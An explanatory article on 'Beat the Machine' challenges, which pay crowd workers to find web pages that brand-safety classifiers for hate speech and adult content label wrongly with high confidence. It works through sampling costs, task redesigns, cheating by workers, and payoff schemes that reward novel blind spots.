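# "Beat the Machine" challenges for finding confident classifier errors

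## Confident classifier errors and why routine checks miss them

A "Beat the Machine" challenge tests a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. The organisers pay people to find inputs that the program classifies wrongly but with very high confidence. The method dates from 2011, when *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, described a first trial on classifiers that detect hate speech and adult content on web pages.

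The running example is a firm that screens web pages for advertisers, who do not want their brands to appear next to racist or antisemitic material or their money to support it. The firm builds a classifier that uses a page's words, links and images to label it hateful or harmless. The classifier also returns a confidence score from 0 to 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the label is right. A score of 0.98 means an estimated 2% chance of a mistake, while a score of 0.55 is barely better than a coin toss.

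This kind of screening is now an industry called brand safety. Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*. A provider collects the text of a page, applies language-processing models and fixed rules to it, and assigns a risk level in each of several categories, such as violence, adult content or hate speech. When advertising space on the page is auctioned, the software that bids for an advertiser does not bid if the page fails to meet that advertiser's requirements.

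The classifier can pass a hateful page as harmless, which is a false negative, or mark a harmless page as hateful, which is a false positive. Both errors cost money. Smith and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks an article on breast cancer research because it contains the word "breast", so the publisher loses income and the advertiser loses readers. False negatives can cost a platform its advertisers, as when AT&T, Pepsi and Verizon pulled their advertisements from YouTube after finding them beside extremist or otherwise unsuitable content. Attenberg and colleagues treat the false negative as the severe error, since one bad placement can damage a company's public image.

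### Known and unknown unknowns

Attenberg and colleagues sort errors by the classifier's confidence score, using terms borrowed from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary. A known unknown is an input on which the classifier reports low confidence, so an error there would be no surprise. An unknown unknown is an input that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. A firm can guard against known unknowns by, for example, sending every page that scores 0.55 to a human reviewer or keeping advertisements off it, but it takes no such precaution with a page that scores 0.99.

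Later authors use the terms in nearly the same way. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) defines an unknown unknown as an input on which a classifier makes a high-confidence mistake. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses the same definition, but counts a low-confidence input as a known unknown only if the classifier mislabels it.

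According to Lakkaraju and colleagues, a classifier can be confident and wrong when its training data differ from the data it is used on. Suppose someone trains an image classifier on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes in those pictures, so the classifier may learn to rely on colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label white dogs as cats with high confidence. White dogs would be a blind spot, a group of similar inputs on which the classifier is regularly confident and wrong. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) documents high-confidence errors in a newer design, the neural language model BERT.

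One objection to this definition is that it counts errors that are expected from the scores. A score of 0.95 means that one label in twenty should be wrong, so 10,000 pages with that score should include about 500 errors. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) therefore proposes searching for places where errors are more frequent than the scores imply. The distinction doesn't matter to an advertiser whose name appears beside a hateful page, but it matters to an engineer, because a single error at 0.95 may be chance, while thirty similar ones point to something the classifier never learned.

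### The setting that Attenberg and colleagues have in mind

Attenberg and colleagues offer their method only for classifiers that meet four conditions. The hate speech example meets some of these more clearly than others.

"Beat the Machine" requires a clear true label, meaning that every page either contains hate speech or does not, and nobody would dispute the answer once they had it. The paper assumes this for simplicity, and it is the shakiest of the four requirements. Smith and colleagues compared the ratings that three leading providers gave to 4,352 news articles. Where at least one provider had marked an article unsafe in some category, a second provider rating the same category disagreed 62.40% of the time. For hate speech, the ratings were inconsistent in 87% of cases. Some of this must reflect different standards, since each provider draws up its own categories and risk levels,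 and news reports about hatred are harder to classify than hateful pages. Still, a challenge pays people for finding errors, so someone has to decide what counts as one. Where competent people would disagree about a page, a "confident error" may only be a disagreement about the definition.

The owner must also want to understand the errors, especially whether they follow a pattern, such as a kind of hate speech that the classifier misses because its builders never thought of it. An owner who needs only an overall error rate has less use for a collection of striking failures.

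Another condition is that the correct label does not come to light on its own. Credit card fraud does come to light, because the customer sees the false charge and calls the bank. With targeted marketing, the company soon learns who bought the product. But when a classifier passes a hateful page as harmless, the page carries its advertisement, and its owner, who collects the money, has no reason to complain. Operating figures don't reveal these misses either. Facebook (2021) reported that its systems had detected over 97% of the hate speech it removed before anyone flagged it, up from 23.6%, and added that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Misses tend to be found when an outsider looks for them. Adalytics' *"AI" brand safety technology*, an outside audit, found advertisements for IKEA and Grammarly on pages with racist slurs or threats in their titles, although the advertisements'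 code referred to brand safety services.

Finally, some of the cases that matter most are very rare. Attenberg and colleagues put hate speech at less than 0.1% of web pages, and particular kinds of it are rarer still. For example, they had come across hatred of dwarves and of data miners, both of which are less common than racial hatred. Builders often overlook a kind of page because it is rare. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) gives a roughly similar figure, estimating that 0.10% to 0.11% of content views on the platform included hate speech. Because this is a share of views on one moderated site, it makes the figure for web pages more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

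### What a random check costs

The obvious way to find errors is to draw pages at random and have people read them. Attenberg and colleagues work out what this would take if 0.1% of pages are hateful and the classifier errs on 5% of each class. (Their text has "95% error rate", a slip for 95% accuracy; the results they give fit only the latter.) The share of all pages that are hateful and missed is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. A random sample of that size would on average look like this:

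| | Labelled hateful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hateful pages | 19 | 1 |
| 19,980 harmless pages | 999 | 18,981 |

So the reviewers read 20,000 pages on average to find one false negative, and come across about 1,000 false positives as they do. A sample of 20,000 pages has a 37% chance of containing no false negatives, and it takes about 60,000 pages to be 95% sure of at least one. Reliable labels often need more than one reader per page, which multiplies the work. The false negative they find may well be a known unknown.

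Although this error is rare, a system that filters a billion pages at these rates passes 50,000 hateful ones.

Accuracy, the usual summary figure, hides all this. The classifier in the table labels 95% of pages correctly, while a program that called every page harmless would score 99.9% and catch nothing. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) raises the problem because that EU law requires platforms to report indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy. The paper argues for two other measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that truly belong to the sought class, here 19 of 1,018, or about 2%. Recall is the share of the sought class that the classifier catches, here 19 of 20. Precision is easier to measure because reviewers need only read the flagged pages. To measure recall, they must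 also find the misses among the 18,982 pages that the classifier passed.

### Checking where the score is low

Since random checks waste so much reading, practitioners usually use the confidence score to choose what people read. In the simplest version, described in Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, a person checks whether a photo shows a cat only when the system is not certain that it does. Much of active learning, the study of which examples are most worth a human label, follows the same rule. *Active Learning for Crowd-Sourced Databases* (2012) argues that labeling an item on which the classifier is highly confident "wastes resources" because the human will most likely agree with it.

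The rule works well if the scores are accurate. A page scored 0.55 then has a 45% chance of being misclassified and a page scored 0.99 has a 1% chance, so an hour spent reviewing pages of the first kind turns up 45 times as many errors. These near misses are also useful for adjusting a classifier. But the rule uses the scores themselves to decide which pages don't need checking. Attenberg and colleagues say that such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look". In a blind spot, the classifier may report 0.99 and be wrong every time, and a reviewer who reads only the low-scoring pages will never see those errors.

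The "Beat the Machine" paper describes stratified sampling as the standard procedure. Checkers divide the range of the confidence score into *k* bands of equal width and draw *N*/*k* pages at random from each, for a total sample of *N* pages. This is a compromise that gives low-confidence pages, which are few, far more attention than a plain random sample would, while still including some pages from the top band.

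How much is "some"? Take a million pages with the error rates above, and so 50 false negatives. With two labels the score runs from 0.5 to 1, which gives five bands of width 0.1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 800,000 pages fall in the top band, that the other 200,000 spread evenly over the four lower bands, and that each band holds 10 of the false negatives. The expected yield of 1,000 checks is then:

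| | Pages read in top band | False negatives found there | Pages read in lower bands | False negatives found there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 800 | 0.01 | 200 | 0.04 |
| Stratified sample | 200 | 0.0025 | 800 | 0.16 |

Stratifying finds over three times as many false negatives in total as random sampling, but only a quarter as many confident ones, because it moves reading time out of the band that contains them. When reading time is split equally among *k* bands, a band that holds a share *w* of all pages gets 1/(*kw*) times the attention it would get in a random sample. For an accurate classifier, the top band nearly always holds the most pages, so stratifying reduces the attention it gets.

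Stratified sampling is better for estimating the number of errors. Wei and colleagues recommend it for measuring recall at an affordable cost, and the checkers can correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each page by the number of pages it represents. But in the illustration, each sampled page from the top band represents 4,000 pages. A single confident false negative in the sample would add 4,000 to the estimated total, when the true total is 50, and most samples would contain none. The estimate is right on average but does little to identify which pages are misclassified.

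Machine labelling has made a sample of 20,000 pages far cheaper to label than it was in 2011. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest runs daily to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. The system samples items with a probability that rises with their views and with a risk score from the platform's safety models, then weights the results to correct for this. A large language model labels over a million items a day, about 100 times as many as human reviewers, at roughly 5% of the cost.

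That weakens the argument from cost but does not defeat it. A confident false negative has a low risk score, so this design also seldom samples one. The labelling model may also share the classifier's blind spot, in which case both miss the page. Pinterest guards against labelling errors by sending a random subsample to human reviewers and by retesting the model on items that experts have labelled. But the random subsample will still seldom include a rare error that both models make, at the earlier rate of one page in 20,000.

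### Paying people to look

Attenberg and colleagues propose having people search for such errors rather than wait for them to turn up in a sample. They compare this to companies hiring "white hat" hackers to break into their own systems. A searcher, who looks for or writes inputs meant to make the classifier fail, can target a kind of page however rare it is on the web. For example, someone who knows of an obscure site where people vent hatred of dwarves can go straight there.

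This takes many people with varied knowledge, each for a short time and little money. In 2011 the place to find them was a crowd work market, a website where employers post small tasks that anyone the site has approved can do for a small payment. The 2011 team recruited its searchers on the best known one, Amazon Mechanical Turk. It recruited its judges, the trusted people who decide the true label of each submission, elsewhere. According to Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), Mechanical Turk opened in late 2005 and at one time had more than 500,000 workers signed up. It offered surveys, data collection, content moderation and AI training tasks, which typically paid poorly, but some people, including Kauffman, relied on it as a full-time job. Amazon closed it on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*,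 2026), so anyone who repeats the experiment now has to find searchers somewhere else.

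## How the first challenge was built and revised

Before they challenged anyone to beat a classifier, members of the same team paid people to find objectionable pages to use as training examples, which they often needed quickly. Ipeirotis's *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* describes advertisers who needed a new classifier within days, such as a drug company that had to keep its ads off pages about swine flu and an airline that didn't want its ads beside news of a crash.

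### Paying people to find examples

Random sampling is a poor way to find training examples, as it is to find errors, because both are rare. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, put the frequency of objectionable pages at between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million, depending on the category. Even at one in a thousand, someone would have to label 30,000 pages to collect 30 examples. They proposed "guided learning" as an alternative, in which people receive a description of a class and look for examples using a search engine and their own knowledge of the subject. The conference version was published in 2010 as *Why label when you can search?*

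A searcher has to find a page as well as recognise it. According to Attenberg and Provost, finding a few hundred pages of a rare class cost about twice as much per page as labelling did, so 30 hateful pages would cost as much as 60 labels instead of 30,000. They add that searching can even be easier than labelling, because thinking of a hateful page and finding it may take less effort than reading a borderline page closely enough to be sure of its label.

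They tested the idea on six collections of text in which one class was rare, including 35,000 web pages labelled for adult content. They compared classifiers trained on examples picked by active learning with classifiers trained by guided learning, which used equal numbers of examples from each class, as searchers might supply them. They measured the probability that a classifier ranks a random item of the rare class above a random item from outside it. Guided learning raised this probability much faster. On a collection of newsgroup posts, the two methods gave equal value for money only when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one.

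Attenberg and Provost also got an early view of blind spots in these experiments by tracking how the classifier ranked each rare example as active learning went on. Even when the classifier looked very good on the overall measure, its estimates for some groups of rare examples had not changed at all, because active learning had never explored those parts of the collection.

In these comparisons, Attenberg and Provost simulated a searcher by drawing at random from items already known to belong to the class. Real people type the obvious words and open the first results, and Attenberg and Provost acknowledged that such habits could make their findings too optimistic. *Guided Feature Labeling for Budget-Sensitive Learning Under Extreme Class Imbalance* (Attenberg, Melville and Provost, 2010) reports that classifiers trained on pages that people had gathered behaved much like those trained on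 items from the simulated searches.

Ipeirotis reports less encouraging results. After a while, workers submitted pages that resembled ones already in the collection, and the classifier stopped improving. Ipeirotis attributes this to the incentives, which gave workers no reason to look for anything new. The two reports could both be true if the first few hundred pages help a great deal and later ones add little, but Ipeirotis's slides don't include the figures needed to check this.

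Cross-validation, the usual test, also hid the problem. Engineers train the classifier on part of their labelled pages and test it on the rest. If no worker submitted a page expressing hatred of dwarves, neither part contains one, and the classifier can score very well without being able to recognise such pages. Ipeirotis calls the result "blissful ignorance".

Attenberg and Provost had already asked for a way to steer searchers away from cases that the classifier recognises and towards the "far reaches" of the category. "Beat the Machine" does this by asking searchers for hateful pages that the classifier labels as harmless, rather than for any hateful page, so they earn no bonus for more examples of what it has already learned.

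Some theory supports the change. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) studies algorithms that can ask a person to search a database for a counterexample to the current solution, as well as to label items. For some problems, adding search gives an exponential improvement over labelling alone. The theory assumes a helpful searcher, but the 2011 team had to get this help from strangers working for cents.

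### Four versions of the task

In the first version, searchers submitted the addresses of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned a token amount for submitting and a much larger bonus for each page the classifier did get wrong. A judge labelled every page, and the system compared the judge's label with the classifier's.

Searchers had to wait anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours for a verdict, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well. This was a serious handicap because the task depends on trial and error. For example, someone who suspects that the classifier misses insults in Spanish will want to try one page and see the result before trying ten more or dropping the idea.

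Part of that wait was unnecessary, because a classifier can label a page immediately and only the true label has to come from a person. In the second version, the system classified each page immediately, displayed a message such as "The machine believes that this URL contains hate speech", and asked whether the searcher agreed. A searcher who disagreed could submit the page for provisional points, which became cash once a judge confirmed the error.

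Searchers now had quick answers, but they submitted the less useful errors. It was much easier for them to find harmless pages that the classifier marked as hateful than hateful pages that it passed. The earlier example of 20,000 random pages contained 999 false positives and a single false negative, so anyone who tries ordinary pages until the classifier makes an error will nearly always end up with a false positive. At this stage, the bonus was the same for both kinds of error. The organisers didn't need to pay for false positives, because they could find plenty by reading the pages that the classifier had flagged.

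The second version also attracted a lot of cheating. Some people submitted random addresses and always claimed the classifier had mislabeled them, even when it hadn't. This can pay if judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly agrees with the cheat once in a hundred submissions. With a 50-cent bonus, each random address then earns half a cent on average and takes a few seconds to paste.

Cheating also wastes the judges' time, which costs more than the searchers' token payments. Ipeirotis says an undergraduate intern typically checks 200 sites an hour for adult content and earns $15 an hour, or 7.5 cents a site. If a judge works at that rate, checking a hundred junk addresses costs the organisers $7.50.

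In the third version, Attenberg and colleagues split the work into two tasks. In one, participants looked for offensive pages that the classifier labelled harmless, and in the other, for harmless pages that it labelled offensive. Participants found this easier to understand, and the organisers could ask directly for the errors they cared about most. The organisers could also reject some submissions without a judge. If the task is to find hate speech that the classifier misses, a page that it clearly labels as hate speech cannot qualify. Under the old rules, participants had an incentive to submit such pages, call them harmless and hope that the judge would agree.

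The error rates from the 20,000-page example give a rough idea of how much cheating the automatic check would stop. In the task for missed hate speech, it would reject the 1,018 random pages that the classifier labels hateful and pass the other 18,982, so about 95% of the random addresses a cheat pasted in would still reach a judge. In the task for false alarms, it would reject those 18,982 pages, and 999 of the remaining 1,018 would be genuine errors, so nearly all the cheat's remaining submissions would be valid. The check is therefore weakest in the task that matters most, where the judges remain the main defence. Attenberg and colleagues give no count of cheating before or after the change.

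Ipeirotis describes another way of discouraging bad workers, which he tried on labelling tasks. Workers who gave bad answers ran into slow-loading images and error messages that made them accept the task again, while good workers got quick results and more variety. Many of the cheats soon left, and 15% of them began to submit good work, but automated programs carried on.

After the split, the flat bonus still paid as much for a page the classifier was unsure about as for one it labelled with near certainty, so searchers had no reason to prefer unknown unknowns. The fourth version made the bonus rise with the classifier's confidence in its wrong label. It also paid a little for pages the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence.

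### One submission from start to payment

A searcher on Mechanical Turk who has chosen the task of finding hate speech that the classifier misses might know of an obscure forum full of abuse. The searcher pastes in the address of one of its pages, and the system classifies the page while the searcher waits. If the classifier clearly labels the page hateful, the system can reject it immediately.

Suppose instead that the classifier labels the page harmless with a confidence score of 0.97. The searcher sees the label, decides it is wrong and submits the page. The system awards provisional points, close to the maximum of 1,000 because the confidence score is so high. The searcher can also use the points to judge roughly how badly the classifier has failed, and so whether the rest of the forum is worth trying.

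A judge then decides whether the page contains hate speech. If the judge says it does, the points become permanent and the searcher gets paid immediately. If the judge agrees with the classifier, the claim fails. Judging still takes as long as before, but the searcher can look for the next page while waiting.

### Why the judges came from somewhere else

For the fully automated system, Attenberg and colleagues recruited and trained judges through oDesk, a freelancer marketplace separate from Mechanical Turk. For their experiments, they used student interns, who worked in their own system. The only reason the researchers give for keeping judges separate is to avoid "certain issues of gaming", presumably because the judge's label decides whether the searcher gets the bonus. If both came from the same crowd, a searcher could approve their own submissions from a second account or arrange for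 a friend to approve them.

A false approval would waste the bonus and add a false example to the organisers' data. An accurate classifier confidently labels most harmless pages as harmless, so if a judge wrongly calls one of them hateful, the system pays close to the top rate and records a confident false negative. The engineers then have a page about gardening, for example, recorded as evidence of a blind spot, with nothing in the record to distinguish it from a real discovery.

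Ipeirotis had seen bad labels from Mechanical Turk, an open market. One worker, asked to rate sites for adult content, marked over 99% of the pornographic ones as suitable for a general audience. A simple error rate may not reveal this problem. If 85% of sites are suitable for everyone, a worker who gives that answer every time is wrong only 15% of the time, while an honest worker who gets 80% of each kind right is wrong 20% of the time. If a worker who called everything harmless were judging missed hate speech, they would agree with the classifier on every page, and no searcher would earn a bonus for finding an error.

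Recruiting judges separately from searchers keeps the two groups from colluding, but the judges may still apply different standards. Ipeirotis gives the example of an honest but strict rater, the chief executive of AdSafe Media, which supported the research. The executive moved 80% of the general-audience sites up to "parental guidance" and every parental-guidance site up to "restricted". A judge that strict would confirm many errors that a more lenient one would reject.

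For ordinary labelling work, Ipeirotis recommends correcting for such differences with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Several people label each item, and the majority vote is the first guess at its true label. The method then estimates how often each person confuses one class with another, recalculates the labels with more weight on reliable people, and repeats both steps until the labels stop changing. A consistently strict rater is very useful under this method because the analyst can predict and undo the strictness. When AdSafe's chief executive said "parental guidance", the site was always suitable for a general audience. The worker who called nearly everything suitable contributes almost no information. Attenberg and colleagues describe no such correction in the challenge, where they relied on trusted judges.

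### Searchers who return to the same hole

The fourth version still had a weakness that could have been expected from the forerunner. Ipeirotis reports that once searchers found a hole in the classifier, they kept probing it. His example is pornography in several languages. Each new page was a real error and could earn a high bonus, but after the first few, the organisers knew about the problem and learned little from further examples.

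Ipeirotis's talk outlines a payoff scheme with three levels. The highest reward goes to a novel error, meaning a confident error from a blind spot that the owner did not yet know about. A confident error that the owner could have predicted earns a medium reward, and a page on which the classifier was already uncertain earns a low one. To apply this scheme, the system needs a record of known blind spots and a way to tell whether a new page belongs to one of them. A second model trained on confirmed errors could do this, and Ipeirotis reports that the errors had enough structure for a model to learn them.

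The team published a longer account of the method in 2015 in the *Journal of Data and Information Quality*. Provost (2017), in *So You've Built a Machine Learning Model… Now What?*, cites that account and gives a simpler and much steeper rule, which pays $1 for beating the machine and a tenth of a cent "if the machine already knows". That phrase clearly covers a page that the classifier labels correctly, and it may also cover another example from a hole that someone has already reported.

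### Use by companies

The first challenge had close ties to AdSafe Media, a company that rated web pages for advertisers. Attenberg and Provost worked on guided learning while at AdSafe, and they report that its analysts used the method in production alongside active learning. AdSafe also supplied expertise and data for the challenge, which paid strangers for beating its classifiers. However, Attenberg and colleagues note that these classifiers were not necessarily ones that any company used in production.

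AdSafe later became Integral Ad Science (Provost, 2020). Provost's curriculum vitae also lists a patent on using human annotators to identify errors in predictive models. The patent suggests that its inventors saw commercial value in the idea, but it is not evidence that the company later ran such challenges.

Provost, Ipeirotis and Attenberg, who founded the method, then took it into finance. They started Detectica, which operated from 2015 to 2019 and built systems to detect misconduct by employees of financial firms. In an undated interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis describes teams of independent financial analysts who come up with cases of misconduct that nobody has caught yet or might not anticipate. Unlike the untrained crowd of 2011, these analysts had considerable expertise. But a bank's emails and chats are confidential, so outsiders cannot browse them as they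 would the web, and may have to invent a case instead of finding one. A judge would then have to decide whether the invented case is realistic as well as whether it counts as misconduct.

Valkanas, Ipeirotis and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Employee Misconduct and Malfeasance*, explain that misconduct, like hate speech, is very rare and usually stays hidden when the system misses it. A large bank may have a quarter of a million employees, and so a hundred million or more employee-days to screen each year. Unknown unknowns matter most because, in their account, regulators impose billion-dollar fines for wrongdoing that a firm was not looking for. Finance is also harder because employees may change their behaviour in response to the system. If it catches fewer people, it may be deterring misconduct, or employees may have learned to avoid detection.

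Detectica's system gave the bank's investigators a search tool, so that the cases they found in their normal work became training examples, as in guided learning. Valkanas and colleagues write that a "beat the machine" challenge is natural to implement once investigators and the system work together. They report no results for the challenge, only experiments on other parts of the system: a way to weight the bank's existing detection rules and a way to estimate how closely employees are connected.

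## What the payoffs encourage searchers to do

Attenberg and colleagues paid searchers 1 cent for every five pages they submitted, whether or not the pages beat the classifier, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page that did. The system displayed the bonus as points, with 1,000 points worth 50 cents. The bonus for a page could be 250 times the base pay of a fifth of a cent. Almost all of a searcher's income therefore depended on the payoff scheme, the rule that sets what a searcher earns for each submission.

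### From a flat bonus to one that rises with confidence

With a flat bonus, a searcher earns the most by collecting the errors that are quickest to find. Many of these will be known unknowns. For example, crude jokes about a rival football team probably get scores close to 0.5. They are easy to find, and the classifier will often get them wrong.

Under the later scheme, a searcher earned the full 50 cents if the classifier was wrong with a confidence score close to 1, and a "proportionally smaller" amount at a score of 0.75. Attenberg and colleagues do not give the formula. The bonus may be 50 cents multiplied by the score, which gives 37.5 cents at 0.75. But with two labels the score never falls below 0.5, so the bonus may instead start from zero at 0.5, which gives 25 cents.

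The table shows what a searcher would earn on average, in cents per page tried, under each rule. The first three rows assume the scores are accurate. The last row shows an invented blind spot where the classifier gives a score of 0.99 and is wrong 80% of the time.

| Score | Chance of an error | Flat 50 cents | 50 cents × score | Bonus starting from zero at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 22.5 | 12.4 | 2.3 |
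| 0.75 | 25% | 12.5 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99, in the blind spot | 80% | 40 | 39.6 | 39.2 |

With a flat bonus, a page from the blind spot is worth less than twice as much as a borderline page, and the searcher has to find the blind spot first. If the bonus starts from zero at 0.5, the blind spot is worth 17 times as much, and borderline pages are hardly worth the effort. This second version fits the paper better because Attenberg and colleagues say the reward is small when the classifier is not very confident. Multiplying by the score would still pay 27.5 cents for an error at 0.55.

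The third row shows that searchers earn little by picking pages only because the classifier is confident about them. Where the scores are accurate, confident labels are nearly always right, so trying such pages at random earns half a cent per page under any of these rules. Searchers can earn well only where the classifier's confidence is misplaced, which is where its owner wants them to look.

The researchers do not say how large the small bonus for correct but uncertain labels was, or why they offered it. Their example is a hate speech page that the classifier considered 60% likely to contain hate speech. The bonus may have been a consolation for a near miss, or a way to collect borderline pages for adjusting the classifier. With the bonus, a searcher who can find hateful pages near the dividing line earns something whichever label the classifier picks, so the bonus has to stay small or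 searchers could make an income from it alone.

Paying by confidence does not reward novelty, however. The bonus for a page depends only on the classifier's score and the judge's label, so a searcher earns as much for the fiftieth page from a blind spot as for the first.

### An invented example

Suppose a searcher already knows of a blind spot. Trying a page from it takes one minute and produces a confident error 80% of the time. Looking for a new blind spot takes five minutes a try and succeeds 10% of the time. All of these numbers are invented. If every confident error pays 50 cents, the earnings are:

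- known blind spot: 0.80 × 50 cents ÷ 1 minute = 40 cents a minute
- search for a new one: 0.10 × 50 cents ÷ 5 minutes = 1 cent a minute

Anyone working for the money will stay in the known blind spot. An hour there produces 48 errors and costs the owner $24 in bonuses, nearly all of it for information the owner already has. This fits the repeat probing that Ipeirotis saw in the live system.

The owner could pay less for repeats. If a repeat error pays *R* cents, a searcher earns 0.8*R* cents a minute from the known blind spot, which is less than the 1 cent a minute from new search only when *R* is under 1.25. More generally, if a first find pays *F* cents, searching for something new earns more when 0.02*F* is greater than 0.8*R*, so a first find has to pay over 40 times as much as a repeat. The ratio depends on these numbers, but it will be large whenever known blind spots are easy to exploit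 and new ones are hard to find.

The three-level scheme in Ipeirotis's 2011 talk reflects this difference. It gives a high reward for an unexpected confident error, a medium reward for an expected one and a low reward for an uncertain case, but the talk gives no amounts. In the example, a medium reward of half the top rate would still earn the searcher 20 cents a minute for repeats against 1 cent for new search, so the searcher would keep submitting repeats. For new search to pay as well with a top rate of 50 cents, the medium reward would have to be about a cent, and the lowest reward even less. Provost's later rule of $1 against a tenth of a cent would create a large enough gap, provided that the lower rate covers repeats.

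### What a first find is worth to the searcher

The comparison so far understates the value of a first find. Someone who discovers a blind spot can go back to it for more errors, so the discovery is worth its own bonus plus whatever those errors pay.

Suppose a searcher has four hours and does not yet know of any blind spot. If one try in ten succeeds and each try takes five minutes, finding a blind spot takes 50 minutes on average. If it does take 50 minutes, and repeats pay the full 50 cents, the searcher earns 50 cents for the discovery and $76 in the remaining 190 minutes. That averages about 32 cents a minute over the four hours, although the search on its own pays only 1 cent a minute. Full pay for repeats therefore gives the searcher a strong motive to find a first blind spot, but no reason to look for another until that one runs out of pages or the owner stops paying for it. Twenty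 such searchers would bring the owner at most twenty discoveries and about 3,000 repeats, and the repeats would cost about $1,500.

Now suppose the owner cuts the pay for repeats to 1 cent and changes nothing else. Searching for new blind spots then pays better than submitting repeats, at 60 cents an hour against 48, but few people would do either. The cut has removed most of a discovery's value to searchers, so the owner has to pay more for the first find. If searchers expect $6 an hour, a discovery that takes 50 minutes must pay $5. The owner then gets nearly five new blind spots for the $24 that an hour of repeats used to cost.

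As a compromise, the owner could pay the discoverer in full for a limited number of repeats. With a limit of 20, a searcher who spent 50 minutes finding the blind spot and 25 minutes collecting the repeats would earn $10.50, or $8.40 an hour. The owner would pay more for each discovery but would get 21 examples of it, making it easier to see what the pages have in common. Ipeirotis does not propose such a limit. It would keep some of the motive that repeat pay provides.

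Exploring is also riskier than returning to a known blind spot. An hour allows 12 tries, and the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 to the power of 12, or 28%. The searcher would then earn only the base pay of 2.4 cents for the hour. *Incentives and Creativity in Groups* (Sarrazin, 2026), a review of research on rewards and creativity, reports that payment schemes encourage exploration when they tolerate early failure and reward long-run success. A challenge could do this by paying a modest hourly rate for honest but unsuccessful searching, though the organisers would need a way to tell it from idling.

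A bigger prize for first finds also attracts cheats. If a judge wrongly approves one junk page in a hundred, as in the earlier example, each junk page earns an average of 5 cents at $5 an error, instead of half a cent. A cheat pasting in six addresses a minute would make 30 cents a minute, three times as much as an honest explorer. The novelty rule doesn't prevent this, because a harmless page mistakenly judged hateful will probably look unlike any earlier find and so qualify for the top rate. Organisers could have a second judge check each page before paying that rate. If the two judges make mistakes independently, only one junk page in 10,000 gets through, and the cheat's income falls to 0.3 cents a minute.

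### Deciding that an error was expected

Ipeirotis does not say how the system would decide that an error was already expected, or whether anyone put the three-level scheme into practice. The system would most likely use the second model mentioned earlier, which was trained on confirmed errors, but this is an inference.

The team would train the second model on pages that the classifier had labelled with high confidence, so that it learned to tell the pages that judges found were labelled wrongly from those labelled correctly. When a searcher submitted a new page, this model would estimate the chance that the classifier was wrong about it. For an error that a judge confirmed, the searcher would get the medium reward if that chance was high, because the owner could have predicted the error, and the top reward if it was low.

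Attenberg and colleagues trained a model on the errors that searchers found, to separate hateful pages that the classifier had missed from harmless pages that it had flagged. Every page in the training data was therefore an error of one kind or the other. The model's success suggests that the errors follow patterns, but does not establish that a model could pick out likely errors among the far more numerous pages that the classifier labels correctly.

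Such a model would also need a threshold for how different a page must be to count as new. Ipeirotis's example of repeat probing was pornography in several languages. Suppose a searcher has reported Spanish pages and now submits a Portuguese one. An engineer would probably call this the same blind spot, because the classifier was trained mostly on English. A model that compares words might rate the pages as very different and pay the top rate again for each language. But a model that rates too many pages as similar will underpay real discoveries, and searchers who lose a $5 reward without understanding why may give up.

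Delay in retraining the second model is another problem. Until the team retrains it, a newly discovered blind spot still counts as unexpected, and every page from it earns the top rate. A searcher who finds 48 errors an hour at $5 each could collect $240. The system would need to update the model after each confirmed find, or hold back payment for similar pages that arrive together.

The owner could instead keep a written list of known blind spots and ask the judges, who read every page anyway, whether each error belongs to one of them. People would handle the Portuguese example better than a simple model. But searchers would have to wait for a judge's decision before learning whether a find was new, and the team had redesigned the task to remove this kind of delay. A second model's estimate could count toward the provisional points immediately.

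### Paying more for common errors

The three-level scheme would pay the same for a new blind spot whether it contained forty pages or forty million. Ipeirotis says the team plans to measure how common a newly found error is on the web and pay more for common ones. The suggested method, "query by document", uses the whole page as a search query to find similar pages. The number of those pages that the classifier also gets wrong would indicate the size of the blind spot.

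Paying more for common blind spots would discourage searchers from hunting for oddities that no advertiser is likely to meet. It would also reduce the pay for rare kinds of hatred, such as hatred of dwarves, which random checks are especially unlikely to find. Since a single bad placement can embarrass an advertiser, the owner might prefer to pay a minimum for any new blind spot and more if it is common. The extra pay for common blind spots would not stop searchers from submitting repeats, because the hundredth page from the same blind spot would earn as much extra as the first.

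*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a formal scheme that deals with size and novelty together. Bias bounties invite outsiders to find groups of inputs on which a model does badly. Under the proposed rules, a participant submits a description of a group and an improved model for it, and the organisers test the improvement on held-back labelled data. If it passes, an algorithm builds it into the main model. The payment is proportional to the group's share of all inputs multiplied by the reduction in the error rate within the group.

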